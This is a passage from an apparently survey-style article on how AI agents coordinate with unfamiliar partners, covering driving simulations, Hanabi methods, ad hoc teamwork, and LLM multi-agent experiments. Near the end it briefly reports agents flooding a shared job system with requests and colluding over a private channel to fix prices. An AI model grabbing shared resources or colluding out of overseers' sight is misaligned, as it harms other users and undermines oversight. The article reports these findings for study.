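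Replayed human drivers probably make newcomers look worse than they are, because a replayed vehicle follows its recorded path even when a person would have braked or steered away. Counting only collisions that the newcomer caused removes only some of this error. Cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model react, at least by slowing down for the vehicle ahead, so the tenfold gap can't be wholly due to unresponsive traffic.

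Extra caution doesn't solve the problem either, because giving way when in doubt is a safe default only if other drivers expect it. BehaviorBench also reports tests of a single network trained with aggressive, normal and cautious settings, each tried among cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model. The aggressive setting caused the most collisions, but the cautious one collided slightly more often than the normal one. BehaviorBench's explanation is that hesitating in dense traffic can itself provoke dangerous situations.

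### Varied partners

One remedy is to practise with many kinds of driver, as Gigaflow's cars did when the researchers randomised each car's rewards. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* calls this approach highly effective but lists two drawbacks. It takes an enormous amount of practice, and designers must choose a range of rewards instead of a single set. If no rewards in that range produce a driver who behaves like the locals, the variety may not help.

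Gigaflow had never trained on human driving, so its low collision rate in recorded American traffic is a good sign, but we can't tell from this result how much was due to varied partners and how much to the large amount of practice. BehaviorBench found that 100 billion steps brought no steady improvement, which suggests that practice alone would not have been enough.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

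Another remedy resembles the one on the grid, where a newcomer learned from a few observations of the group it would join, but here the observations are of human drivers. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested how much of this data a driving network needs. They first trained an imitator on a small sample of recorded human driving. They then trained a new network from scratch by self-play, with 1 point for reaching a goal and a loss of 1 point for a collision or for leaving the road. During self-play they added a penalty for departing from the imitator, equal to a small weight times

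Σ τ(*a*) log [τ(*a*) / π(*a*)],

where τ(*a*) is the probability that the imitator would take action *a* in the current situation, π(*a*) is the probability that the new network would take it, and the sum covers all possible actions. If the imitator would brake with probability 80% and so would the network, the sum is 0. If the network would brake with probability only 20%, the sum is about 0.83.

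Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents had to match the existing group only in situations that their observations covered, whereas this penalty applies in every situation the simulated car encounters, because the imitator can always produce an action, however rough. Those actions are often bad. On its own, the imitator trained on 30 minutes of driving completed only 37% of scenes safely among replayed human drivers, compared with 97% for the network trained with it, so the reward evidently corrected most of the imitator's mistakes.

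Cornelisse and colleagues tested the results in 10,000 new scenes, with one car under the network's control and replayed human drivers around it.

| Human driving used | Collisions the car caused | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

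Thirty minutes of human data cut the collisions that the car caused by two-thirds, and more data added little. The remaining collisions were also milder. The risk of serious injury rises substantially when a collision changes a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, and the share of collisions above that level fell from 23.3% without human data to 2.0% with it. But cars with human data left the road about twice as often, so the share of scenes completed safely hardly changed, at 96.7% without human data and 96.8% with 30 minutes of it.

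It is less clear that the cars learned human conventions. Cars trained with human data took 6.4 seconds on average to reach their goals, compared with 3.8 seconds for those trained without it. They also kept longer gaps and gave way more at junctions. A car that drives more slowly and keeps its distance will hit fewer people under almost any convention, so some of the improvement may come from ordinary caution, which the reward alone did not encourage.

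Imitation alone did worse. A leading imitation model trained on the whole dataset, about 52 days of driving, caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. Cars that practised only against replayed human drivers did best in that traffic, causing collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes, but the rate was 0.8% to 1.2% when they met copies of themselves. Fitting closely to human drivers seems to have made them worse at driving among their own copies, which matters for a company whose cars will meet one another as well as people.

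Driving that looks human is not necessarily safer. *SPACeR*, which ties self-play to a large model of human driving, raised a standard realism score from 0.710 to 0.741. But in Cornelisse and colleagues' comparison, the 52-day imitation model had the highest realism score and still caused more collisions than the cars trained with 30 minutes of data.

In the 200 hardest scenes, the cars with human data still caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time. Cornelisse and colleagues note that some of these collisions were practically unavoidable because a replayed vehicle cut in abruptly. They also say it is still unclear how far results with simulated drivers carry over to the road.

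### A planner with rules to fall back on

BehaviorBench takes a third approach, combining a learned network with a planner that follows written rules. At each moment, the planner assumes that every nearby vehicle will keep its current velocity for four seconds. It considers 15 ways of following its lane at different speeds, scores them for safety, progress and comfort, and picks the best. If all 15 would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, the learned network takes over. The system then simulates several of the network's top-ranked actions for one second before choosing among them.

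The planner can't change lanes and tends to get stuck behind other cars, but it doesn't rely on other drivers to make room. The network is better at negotiating its way through traffic, but it depends more on the other drivers being familiar. The benchmark scores each out of 100. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise, the score depends on the quality of the driving.

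| Scenes and traffic | Rules only | Network only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive scenes, rule-based traffic | 24.0 | 46.7 | 48.5 |
| Interactive scenes, replayed humans | 20.6 | 38.8 | 41.7 |
| Random scenes, rule-based traffic | 63.7 | 58.8 | 65.8 |
| Random scenes, replayed humans | 56.7 | 53.1 | 61.3 |

The combination was best in all four cases, but by only two to three points in the interactive scenes, where fitting in with others matters most. In those scenes it gained nothing among cars of the network's own kind (59.4 against 59.5) and about five points among a mix of aggressive, normal and cautious drivers. This would be expected if rules help mainly with unfamiliar partners. In the random scenes it also gained seven points among familiar cars, so it must have improved ordinary driving too.

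On nuPlan, an established benchmark of mostly routine driving, the network alone scored 91.5 out of 100 for avoiding collisions, the rules alone 97.9, and the combination 98.4, so nearly all the protection came from the rules. In the interactive scenes, a car that stops safely but never reaches its goal also scores zero, so a low total doesn't necessarily mean frequent crashes.

### Clearing a path for an ambulance

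Language models can also follow conflicting driving conventions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) includes a small experiment with two copies of GPT-3.5. The researchers fine-tuned one on American rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. GPT-4 wrote the training examples, and people reviewed them. In each simulation, an image-processing model described the scene to both copies, and each copy chose what its car should do.

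The tuned pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), while a pair of untuned models failed in 2 of 40 (5%), a difference far too large to be due to chance. Each tuned model followed a rule that works well where everyone follows it. But if one car pulls right and the next pulls left, an ambulance behind them has no clear side to pass on.

The untuned pair is an imperfect baseline. Two copies of the same model are likely to make the same choice, so their low failure rate resembles a self-play result. Tuning may also have made the models worse drivers in general, apart from the clash between their rules. Testing a pair tuned on the same country's rules would show whether the tuning or the clash caused the failures, because that pair would fail often only if the tuning itself were the cause.

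The models are also several generations old, and the simulations cover a single manoeuvre. A stronger model might recognise from the traffic or road signs which country it was in and disregard its training. The experiment does not estimate how often current systems would fail, but it does show that teaching an agent the correct local rule can make it less safe where that rule does not apply.

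## Cooperating with a stranger in games and team tasks

Games are a cleaner test than driving of what a newcomer needs to cooperate. Two programs that meet in a card game may share only the rules, whereas a new car shares the road and its markings with the drivers it meets. Two lines of research study this kind of cooperation, and they differ in what the newcomer may assume about its partner.

In zero-shot coordination, agents that trained separately have to cooperate from their first meeting. Their designers may agree on a general training method beforehand, but not on how to play any particular game. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) give the example of several firms whose driverless cars will meet in unfamiliar traffic, and ask which method the firms should choose.

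Ad hoc teamwork assumes less about teammates, since the newcomer joins teammates of any kind, including people, and agents not built to work with outsiders, and has to learn how they behave while working with them.

| | Zero-shot coordination | Ad hoc teamwork |
|---|---|---|
| Who the partner is | An agent from a separate run of the same method | Anyone |
| What designers agree on beforehand | The training method | Nothing |
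| Learning about the partner during play | Usually none | Essential |
| Typical approach | Avoid arbitrary choices | Find out which choices the partner has made |

### The lever game

Hu and colleagues explain the first approach with a game. Two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1 if both players pull the same one, and the tenth gives 0.9. If the players pull different levers, they get nothing. The nine levers have no labels or order, so the players can't tell them apart.

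Agents that train through self-play learn to pull one of the nine levers with a reward of 1, rather than the odd lever with a reward of 0.9. Which of the nine they settle on depends on chance in training, so two agents from separate runs match about one time in nine, for an expected reward of 1/9 × 1 ≈ 0.11. They would have received 0.9 every time if both had pulled the odd lever, but a method that only maximises a team's score with itself will never choose it.

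The odd lever works like a Schelling focal point, except that it stands out because of the game's rules rather than anything the players know about the world.

### Training against relabelled copies

Other-Play is a training method based on this reasoning. Let *J*(π₁, π₂) be the expected reward when one player follows policy π₁ and the other follows π₂. Self-play searches for the pair of policies with the highest *J*.

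A symmetry φ is a way of relabelling the game that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping two of the nine levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the odd lever isn't. Write φ(π₂) for the policy π₂ after relabelling. Other-Play looks for the policies with the highest average of

*J*(π₁, φ(π₂))

over all the symmetries φ. The argument for this objective has three steps.

1. Relabelling both players in the same way changes nothing, because the relabelled game is the same game.
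2. Relabelling one player at random therefore gives the same average reward as relabelling each player separately at random.
3. Separate random relabelling describes what happens when two laboratories train agents independently, since each agent breaks ties in its own way.

The objective therefore measures how well an agent would do with a stranger from the same method. In the lever game, suppose a policy pulls one of the nine levers with total probability *p* and the odd lever otherwise. Its average reward with a relabelled copy is

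*p*²/9 + 0.9(1 − *p*)².

The expected score is 0.11 when *p* is 1, 0.9 when *p* is 0, and below 0.9 for every value in between. In 30 training runs, Other-Play agents learned to pull the odd lever and scored 0.9 both with themselves and with strangers. Hu and colleagues also prove that if one designer uses Other-Play, another designer can't do better with a different method.

Other-Play helps only if the game contains something that stands out, like the odd lever. At the unmarked crossing, giving way to the right and giving way to the left are mirror images, so the method can't choose between them. If each driver enters with probability *q*, their expected total payoff is 2*q*(1 − *q*) − 20*q*² = 2*q* − 22*q*², which is highest when *q* is 1/22. Drivers who maximize that total would crash in only 1 meeting out of 484, but both would wait in 91% of meetings, whereas an arbitrary rule such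 as giving way to the right would get one car across every time.

### Other-Play in Hanabi

Most research on cooperation between strangers uses Hanabi, a card game in which the players work together to build five stacks, one for each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5. Each player can see the other's cards but not his own. On his turn he plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a small supply of tokens to give a hint, which points out every card of one colour or one number in his partner's hand. If he plays a card that doesn't fit any stack, the players lose one of their three lives. Losing all three ends the game, normally with a score of 0. The maximum score is 25.

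Because hints are scarce, good players use each one to convey more than its literal meaning. If players share the right convention, "this card is green" can also mean "play it now".

The colours are interchangeable, so Hu and colleagues used them as the symmetry. They trained 12 agents with each of four methods, all built on the existing Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), and tested every pair.

| Method | With itself | With an agent from another run |
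|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with practice at predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Scores in self-play are almost identical, while those in cross-play range from 2.5 to 22. A team's score with its own copies is therefore almost no help in predicting how well it will work with a newcomer.

In a small test with 20 members of a board game club, people averaged 15.75 points with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a strong self-play agent. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Players in this test kept their points after a third mistake, so the scores aren't comparable with those in the table.

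Other-Play removes only the codes that depend on telling interchangeable things apart. One of its agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". That code still works when the colours are shuffled, but a stranger would have no way to guess it.

### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) went further and removed learned codes altogether. The paper illustrates the method with a game in which Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a barrier, has to guess. A correct guess gains the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove the barrier, or end the game for a guaranteed 1 point. Bob can decline to guess, for 0.5 points.

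Self-play agents learn to use the light, but "on" means dog in some runs and cat in others. When Hu and colleagues paired agents from different runs, about half the pairs scored 10 and the rest scored −10.

An agent trained by off-belief learning interprets past moves as if the players had made them at random, but expects sensible play from now on.

- If the light is on, Bob learns nothing, because a random Alice would light it as often for a cat as for a dog. A guess is worth 0 on average, so he takes the 0.5.
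- If the barrier is gone, Bob can see the pet, whatever Alice's reasons were. He guesses correctly, and the pair gets 10 − 5 = 5.
- Alice expects Bob to play this way, so she compares 0.5 for the light, 1 for stopping and 5 for the barrier, and removes the barrier.

In Hanabi, the training program replaces the hidden cards at each turn with a new hand that fits what the agent has literally seen, then plays the next moves from there. The new hand doesn't depend on the partner's habits, so a private code can't form. Hu and colleagues prove that the method has only one solution for a given starting assumption, so agents from separate runs should play alike.

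Giving up codes lowers the score a pair can reach. The pair in the pet game earns 5, when a shared code would earn 10. In Hanabi, agents trained this way scored 20.9 when paired with themselves, about three points less than the best self-play agents. They scored the same when paired with agents from other training runs.

Repeating the process recovers most of the loss. A second-level agent interprets past moves as if a first-level agent had made them, so it assumes that a hint probably concerns a useful card. By the fourth level, agents scored 24.1 with themselves and 23.8 with agents from other runs. These agents use conventions again, but any laboratory that follows the same steps should reach the same ones.

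The method also requires players to take turns. If two players must choose at once, as with the levers, it reduces to self-play. A designer can order the moves artificially, but the order affects the result, so the laboratories have to agree on the order too.

### Language models and the pet game

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave the pet game to language models and told them to aim for a high score with an independently developed partner. Pairs of different models averaged well below the 5 points they could have guaranteed. In one failure, Gemini 3 Pro took "light on" to mean cat and GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog. Each model called its choice the usual or natural one, although Gemini had just written in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either.

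Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe solution. Among newer models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the barrier more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2 had. Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was a copy of itself cut the share of games in which it removed the barrier from about 75% to 5%, but it still had no consistent code to use instead.

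Giving every model the same short statement of general principles for coordination did work, and the models then consistently took the sure 5. This is the written equivalent of agreeing on a training method. It is easy to do, but it helps only if the partner's developer has adopted the same principles.

### Partners who do use conventions

The main criticism of this work is that an agent trained to avoid arbitrary conventions does badly with partners who rely on them. Hammond, Craggs and colleagues make this criticism in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024), and the scores that Hu and colleagues report for off-belief learning support it.

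| Agent | With itself | With another run | With an agent that hints by number | With an agent that hints by colour | With an imitator of human players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 10.8 | 13.2 | 13.6 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 14.5 | 21.8 | 16.8 |

The agent that hints by number was itself trained with Other-Play, which explains why Other-Play scores 22.8 with it. Other-Play loses most of its points with partners that have other habits. Off-belief learning loses fewer, but it still scores lower with every outside partner than with agents trained the same way.

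People rely on conventions. In Hanabi, one can calculate exactly how likely a card is to fail if the player knows only the literal content of the hints and what is visible on the table. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) compared that figure with how often cards actually failed. Human pairs' cards failed 26.2 percentage points less often than predicted, so their partners' choices must have conveyed something more. These pairs played on a website whose community publishes a system of conventions, and casual players would probably show a smaller gap. For pairs of simple rule-based programs, the gap was −0.6 points.

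Fukushima and colleagues also examined games between people and three older AI partners. People took similar risks with all three, playing cards that had a 38% to 41% chance of failing based on the literal information alone. But only 14.4% of those cards failed with a partner that chose its hints by reasoning about intent, compared with 34.4% with a partner that didn't. This is probably because people kept reading intentions into hints that had none. A newcomer without conventions can therefore be a hazard to partners who assume it has them.

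The criticism is weaker for the higher levels of off-belief learning. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained stand-ins for human players on over 100,000 two-player games, then tested other agents by pairing them with the stand-ins. The stand-ins scored 22.8 with one another. A level-4 off-belief agent, trained without any human games, scored 21.0 with them. The best method that learned from 1,858 human games scored 19.4, and Other-Play scored 13.9.

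Hammond and colleagues use symmetries for the opposite purpose, to teach an agent to recognise as many conventions as possible. They tested this on a two-round version of the lever game with ten equal levers, in which the agent sees its partner's first choice before the second round. Each partner always pulls one particular lever. An agent trained with partners that used only five of the levers scored 0.6 on average with partners that used all ten, because it failed to follow them to an unfamiliar lever. An agent trained with the levers shuffled scored 1.1, which is a one-in-ten chance of matching in the first round plus a certain match in the second.

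In Hanabi, the same technique raised scores with unfamiliar SAD partners from 13.1 to 15.4 but lowered them with off-belief partners. The newcomer had learned that colour hints are risky with strangers and gave fewer of them, but off-belief agents need those hints. Preparing an agent for one population of strangers can make it play worse with another.

### Working out who the partner is

Research on ad hoc teamwork usually treats cooperating with strangers as a problem of identifying what type of teammate each one is. The newcomer starts with a list of types, each describing how a teammate might behave, and updates the probability of each type as it watches. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) describes Bayesian updating as the dominant approach, often with every type equally likely at the start.

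Suppose a warehouse robot joins another at a place where two aisles cross, and the payoffs are those of the crossing game. The newcomer considers two types. A cautious robot gives way 95% of the time and a pushy one 40% of the time. After the newcomer has seen its teammate give way three times in a row, the probability that the teammate is cautious is

(0.5 × 0.95³) / (0.5 × 0.95³ + 0.5 × 0.4³) = 93%.

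To predict the next meeting, the newcomer averages over both types: 0.93 × 95% + 0.07 × 40% = 91%.

| Times the teammate has given way | Probability that it is cautious | Probability that it gives way next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 68% |
| 1 | 70% | 79% |
| 2 | 85% | 87% |
| 3 | 93% | 91% |

The newcomer should enter only if it is more than 10/11 (90.9%) sure that its teammate will wait, so it has to wait for three meetings and can go first at the fourth. If the teammate then fails to wait once, the probability that the teammate is cautious drops to 53%, and the newcomer has to start waiting again.

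The method's weakness is that its list of types may not include one that fits the real teammate. If the teammate gives way only when it is carrying nothing, neither type describes it, but the calculation will still divide all the probability between the two. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (2023) reviews early work in which experts wrote the types by hand.

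Later methods draw on experience instead. The survey describes PLASTIC-Policy, which keeps records of earlier teams. After each event, it finds the most similar situation in each team's record and checks how closely what followed resembles what just happened. *RecBayes* (2025) trains a network to recognise a known team and its task without ever observing the teammates' actions directly. Both methods still depend on the new team resembling one the agent has met before.

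### Teams that change

Real teams gain and lose members, which makes it harder to identify teammates. If another robot replaces the cautious one after three meetings, the newcomer should go back to 50% for the replacement and wait through three more meetings. If teammates change more often than that, the newcomer will never be confident enough to go first.

*A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) handles changing teams without a fixed list of teammate types. A network with a memory summarises each teammate's behaviour as a string of numbers, which the system deletes when that teammate leaves. The network learns whatever summary helps it predict teammates' actions and evaluate the team's options. It can cope with an unfamiliar teammate if it has worked with others that behaved similarly.

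*Leveraging Large Language Model for Heterogeneous Ad Hoc Teamwork Collaboration* (2024) considers teams whose members arrive at different times. It notes that most methods in the field need a lot of computing power and are hard to inspect, which makes accidents harder to explain.

### Partners who can adapt too

When a newcomer and its partner both always adapt, each may wait for the other to commit, or they may settle on the first convention they share when a better one was available. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) trains agents for partners that know only some conventions. An earlier version of the paper compares this to two strangers who each speak several languages and try a few before choosing one.

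The training has three stages.

1. Many agents train through self-play, and the researchers group them by who works well with whom. Each group counts as one convention.
2. A second set of agents learns to adapt, but each trains with only some of the groups and so has a limited repertoire.
3. The final agent trains with both sets. It does best if it finds out what its partner can do and then steers towards the most valuable convention that the partner knows.

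The tests used a repeated matching game, a game in which agents meet at a landmark, and an assembly task in which two agents divide up the work. When a partner stuck to the worst convention, most rival methods adopted it within one to three steps, while ConventionPlay agents tried for a better one for three to six. Sriraman and colleagues summarise the effect as a gain of 10–50% with adaptive partners and a loss of 0–5% with fixed ones, but the size varied widely by task. The table shows normalised scores when every convention had a different value.

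| Task | Fixed partners: best rival | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners: best rival | Adaptive partners: ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 37.4 | 36.6 | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| Landmarks | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Assembly | 44.3 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

The gain was largest in the assembly task because rival agents often got stuck there, each repeating harmless actions until the other chose a plan. The shortfall with fixed partners was larger in a version of that task where some conventions were better than others. The score there was 74.3, against 81.3 for the best rival.

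Sriraman and colleagues consider it unrealistic to avoid conventions when working with people, who settle on habits shaped by their own history even if a more obvious solution exists. Their answer suits tasks in which a mismatch does little harm. In the matching game, a failed attempt loses the points for one round. At a crossing, a car that tested whether the other driver would accept a different rule would risk a crash, so it would need a harmless test, such as slowing down early and watching the response.

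### Results with human partners

The most recent test with live players used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score by delivering soups. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent with varied partners, including half-trained ones, in randomly generated kitchens. The agent also had to predict what would happen next, which requires partly anticipating the partner's actions.

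Seventy-three people recruited online each played one short game with each of six kinds of agent. The new agent had the highest average score in both kitchens tested, although it had never trained in either and four of the other five had. Players rated it the most adaptive, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way.

A simpler task suggests that the variety of partners mattered as well as the variety of kitchens. Two agents had to meet at one of two goals. When both the layout and the partner were unfamiliar, agents that had trained in many layouts but only with copies of themselves scored about half as much as agents trained with the new method.

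Language models have done less well with human-like partners in Hanabi, though the published test is old. Dizdarević and colleagues paired DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, with their stand-ins for human players. It averaged 5.4 points in two-player games, and 9.9 when its instructions described the conventions the stand-ins used. Its median score was 0 either way, so in at least half of its games the pair made three mistakes and lost all their points.

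### Lost points and accidents

Most of these scores measure lost reward, which can be a poor guide to harm. Players who pull different levers only miss out on a reward. If they instead received a penalty of 10, as they do for a crash, two strangers from self-play would average 1/9 − 8/9 × 10 = −8.8 instead of 0.11, while two Other-Play agents would still get 0.9. A method's lead on a benchmark therefore depends heavily on how large a penalty the designers set for failure.

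Hanabi comes closer to measuring accidents than most games do, because three mistakes wipe out the score. With the human stand-ins, Other-Play had a mean of 13.9 but a median of 19, so a typical game went well and a minority went very badly. For safety, the share of games that end in three mistakes is more informative than either figure. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) records a similar kind of failure in Overcooked, collisions when people play with its agents, alongside the players' ratings of the teamwork. But a collision in Overcooked only delays the cooks briefly, and no one has established that agents that rarely collide in the game would also be safe around people or machinery.

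Nearly all this work also assumes that the partner means well. In Hanabi, Overcooked and the ConventionPlay tasks, both players receive the same reward, so neither can gain from the other's failure. Type inference could include a hostile type, but the newcomer would have to tell it apart from the others by its behaviour. In the warehouse example, if a robot gave way three times so that it could cause a crash at the fourth meeting, the newcomer would infer just before that meeting that the robot was cautious with 93% probability.

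## Whether messages help agents that have not met

A newcomer that doesn't know the local convention could ask the agents already there, if it has a channel to them. The robot at the aisle crossing, for example, could ask its teammate who goes first instead of watching the teammate give way three times. But a message helps only if the receiver knows the code, and two strangers may have learned different codes in training, like the driver and the lookout with opposite flag codes.

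### Learning a code at the first meeting

Cope and Schoots, in *Channel Randomisation Methods for Zero-Shot Communication*, studied this problem with a game played by two neural networks, a teacher and a student. The game has three things to name and five symbols. First, both players see the things one at a time, and the teacher sends a symbol for each. Then the teacher alone sees one of the things and sends a symbol, and the student has to say which thing it was.

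Because there are 60 possible codes, agents from separate training runs will rarely share one. Six agents that trained in the ordinary way all played perfectly with their own training partners, but with partners they had not trained with, students got 39% of answers right, compared with 33% for guessing.

The students failed even though the teachers had just shown them the code. The teachers used a different symbol for each thing in the demonstration, so a student could have worked out the final answer by watching. But the code had never changed during training, so the students had memorized it and did not need to watch.

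Cope and Schoots tried two ways of making the code change during training.

- In channel permutation, the training program swaps the symbols around at random before each game and keeps the same swaps until the game ends. The student can then succeed only by watching the demonstration. Strangers trained this way got 96% right.
- In message mutation, the program replaces some of the teacher's symbols at random, and both players earn their reward by following whatever code the student received. When the program replaced 30% of symbols, strangers got 98% right. When it replaced all of them, they got only 49%, because the teachers never learned to produce a usable code themselves.

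Channel permutation resembles Other-Play, except that the agents do end up with an arbitrary code, which they settle on when they meet.

Both players must still already share the routine of demonstrating a code and then using it. The demonstration also takes time, which two cars approaching a crossing may not have, and it can cover only things that both agents can see at once. The game is also very small, and its players can only send symbols and guess.

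### Two halves of a maze

Language models don't need such a demonstration, because they have all learned the same human languages. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this lets them work together, using 32 models and a maze on a 6 by 6 grid. Two agents each receive a map with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together show the whole maze. The agents can write to each other in any format and must agree on each step. Another model then reads the conversation and works out the route they took. For comparison, a single agent receives both maps and solves the maze alone.

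Nearly every model did worse at solving mazes with a copy of itself than alone. GPT-4.1-mini could solve mazes by itself, but a pair of copies reached the goal in only 1% of runs. Pairs of GPT-5, the strongest model tested, succeeded in 97% of runs, and the few recorded failures came from a coordinate format that the grading had not allowed for. Today's leading models are stronger still, so the causes of failure matter more than the size of the gap between solo and paired performance.

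One cause was that English leaves some choices open, such as how to write coordinates. In one conversation between two copies of Grok-3, the first agent wrote positions as (row, column) and the second read them as (column, row). The maze ran from (1,1) to (5,5), which look the same in either order, so the mismatch wasn't immediately clear. One sentence can fix this kind of clash between conventions. OpenAI's o3 opened by stating how it would write coordinates, giving its starting position and asking for the missing cells. GPT-4.1-mini explained the symbols on its map but proposed no coordinate system.

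Pairs of different models usually solved a larger share of mazes than two copies of the weaker model and a smaller share than two copies of the stronger one. The table gives the share solved by five such mixed pairs.

| Stronger and weaker model | Two copies of the stronger | Two copies of the weaker | Mixed, stronger speaks first | Mixed, weaker speaks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano | 97% | 5% | 65% | 51% |
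| Grok-3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 64% | 78% | 72% |
| Grok-3-mini and GPT-4.1 | 82% | 23% | 69% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 23% | 48% | 33% |
| o3 and GPT-4.1-mini | 66% | 1% | 52% | 31% |

In Hanabi, by contrast, agents trained by self-play lost most of their points when paired with agents from other training runs. A shared language therefore seems to remove most of the penalty for working with a stranger, and what remains seems to depend largely on the weaker partner's ability. Some penalty may persist, since identical models disagreed less often than different ones. The 23% for Claude Sonnet 4 is probably too low, because its copies sometimes split up to explore separately and the grading method couldn't handle this.

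Pairs of models usually did better when the stronger model spoke first. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1 were an exception, solving 54% of mazes when the weaker GPT-4.1 began and 36% when GPT-5-mini did. The second speaker tends to copy the first one's format, and even o3 partly adopted GPT-4.1-mini's looser style. When Davidson and colleagues had o3 write only the opening message and then replaced it with a weaker model, the pair did substantially better than two weak models. Bringing o3 in later helped less. Since o3 had seen only half the map, its opening message couldn't have revealed the route. The message seems to have helped by setting a convention for the rest of the conversation.

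### Eighty agents and one codebase

In the maze, two agents had to talk about every step, but on a larger project agents can often avoid one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which swarms of 10 to 80 Claude agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and all shared a forum and a code repository. An agent contributed by proposing a change, which counted once it became part of the main version.

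Anthropic recorded the share of proposed changes that agents merged into the main version, and how much each agent worked on files that other agents had also written. Two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on shared files but often produced conflicting changes, which they then abandoned. Their swarms of 80 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes and left most of them open. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while working on shared files.

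Agents that keep to their own files avoid conflicts without any discussion, as drivers do by keeping to a lane. This also means that the agents seldom build on one another's work, so a low number of conflicts doesn't show that a swarm coordinates well. The games were poor whichever model built them, and appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

Other tests of agents that can talk give similar results. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports on more than 650 programming tasks, chosen because two agents' changes were likely to conflict. The agents could message each other in real time and still did poorly. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put teams of 3 to 20 agents with different roles into an online role-playing game with live chat. The best of four models completed 52% of tasks, and teams often confused their roles or lost track of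 the plan. None of the four was a leading model, so stronger ones may do better.

### Eighteen identical branch names

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 copies of one model started work at the same time. Each had to name its branch (a separate line of work on the code), and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic explains that agents with the same model, instructions and history tend to act alike, even with a huge number of options.

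This similarity would help if the agents needed to choose the same name. A random pair of the 30 would match at least 35% of the time (18/30 × 17/29) without communicating, even though they could choose from countless names. The similarity becomes a problem when agents need to choose different names.

Suppose two identical agents have to take different jobs, and each independently takes job A with probability *p*. The probability that they end up with different jobs is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 1/2. If both strongly prefer job A and choose it 95% of the time, that probability is 9.5%. Better reasoning won't help, because both agents reason in the same way. Messages may not help either, because if both agents announce their choices at once, both will probably say "I'll take A".

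Identical agents therefore need something that makes them different. This can be random: if all 30 agents had added a random four-digit number to the same branch name, the chance of any two names clashing would have been about 4%. Giving each agent its own number from 1 to 30 would have ruled out a clash, much as TCAS uses aircraft identification numbers when both units pick the same direction. Roles can also make agents different, but only if the agents know who has which role. In one version of the game experiment, the instructions listed the types of team to form, such as programmers and play testers, but apparently left the agents to decide who would join each team. This may be why the roles made so little difference.

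In Anthropic's job queue experiment, many agents found the same shortcut. They were asked to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Any agent gains by making requests more often than the rest, so similarity isn't the only cause. A fixed order of turns would remove the need to compete, and random pauses between requests would at least spread them out. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on such rules, but adds that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to cooperate. Agents can also use a private channel against everyone else, as they did in another of the experiments, where they fixed prices.

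### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Agents can also clash because they have different instructions. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At the start, no copy knew that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs for each model.

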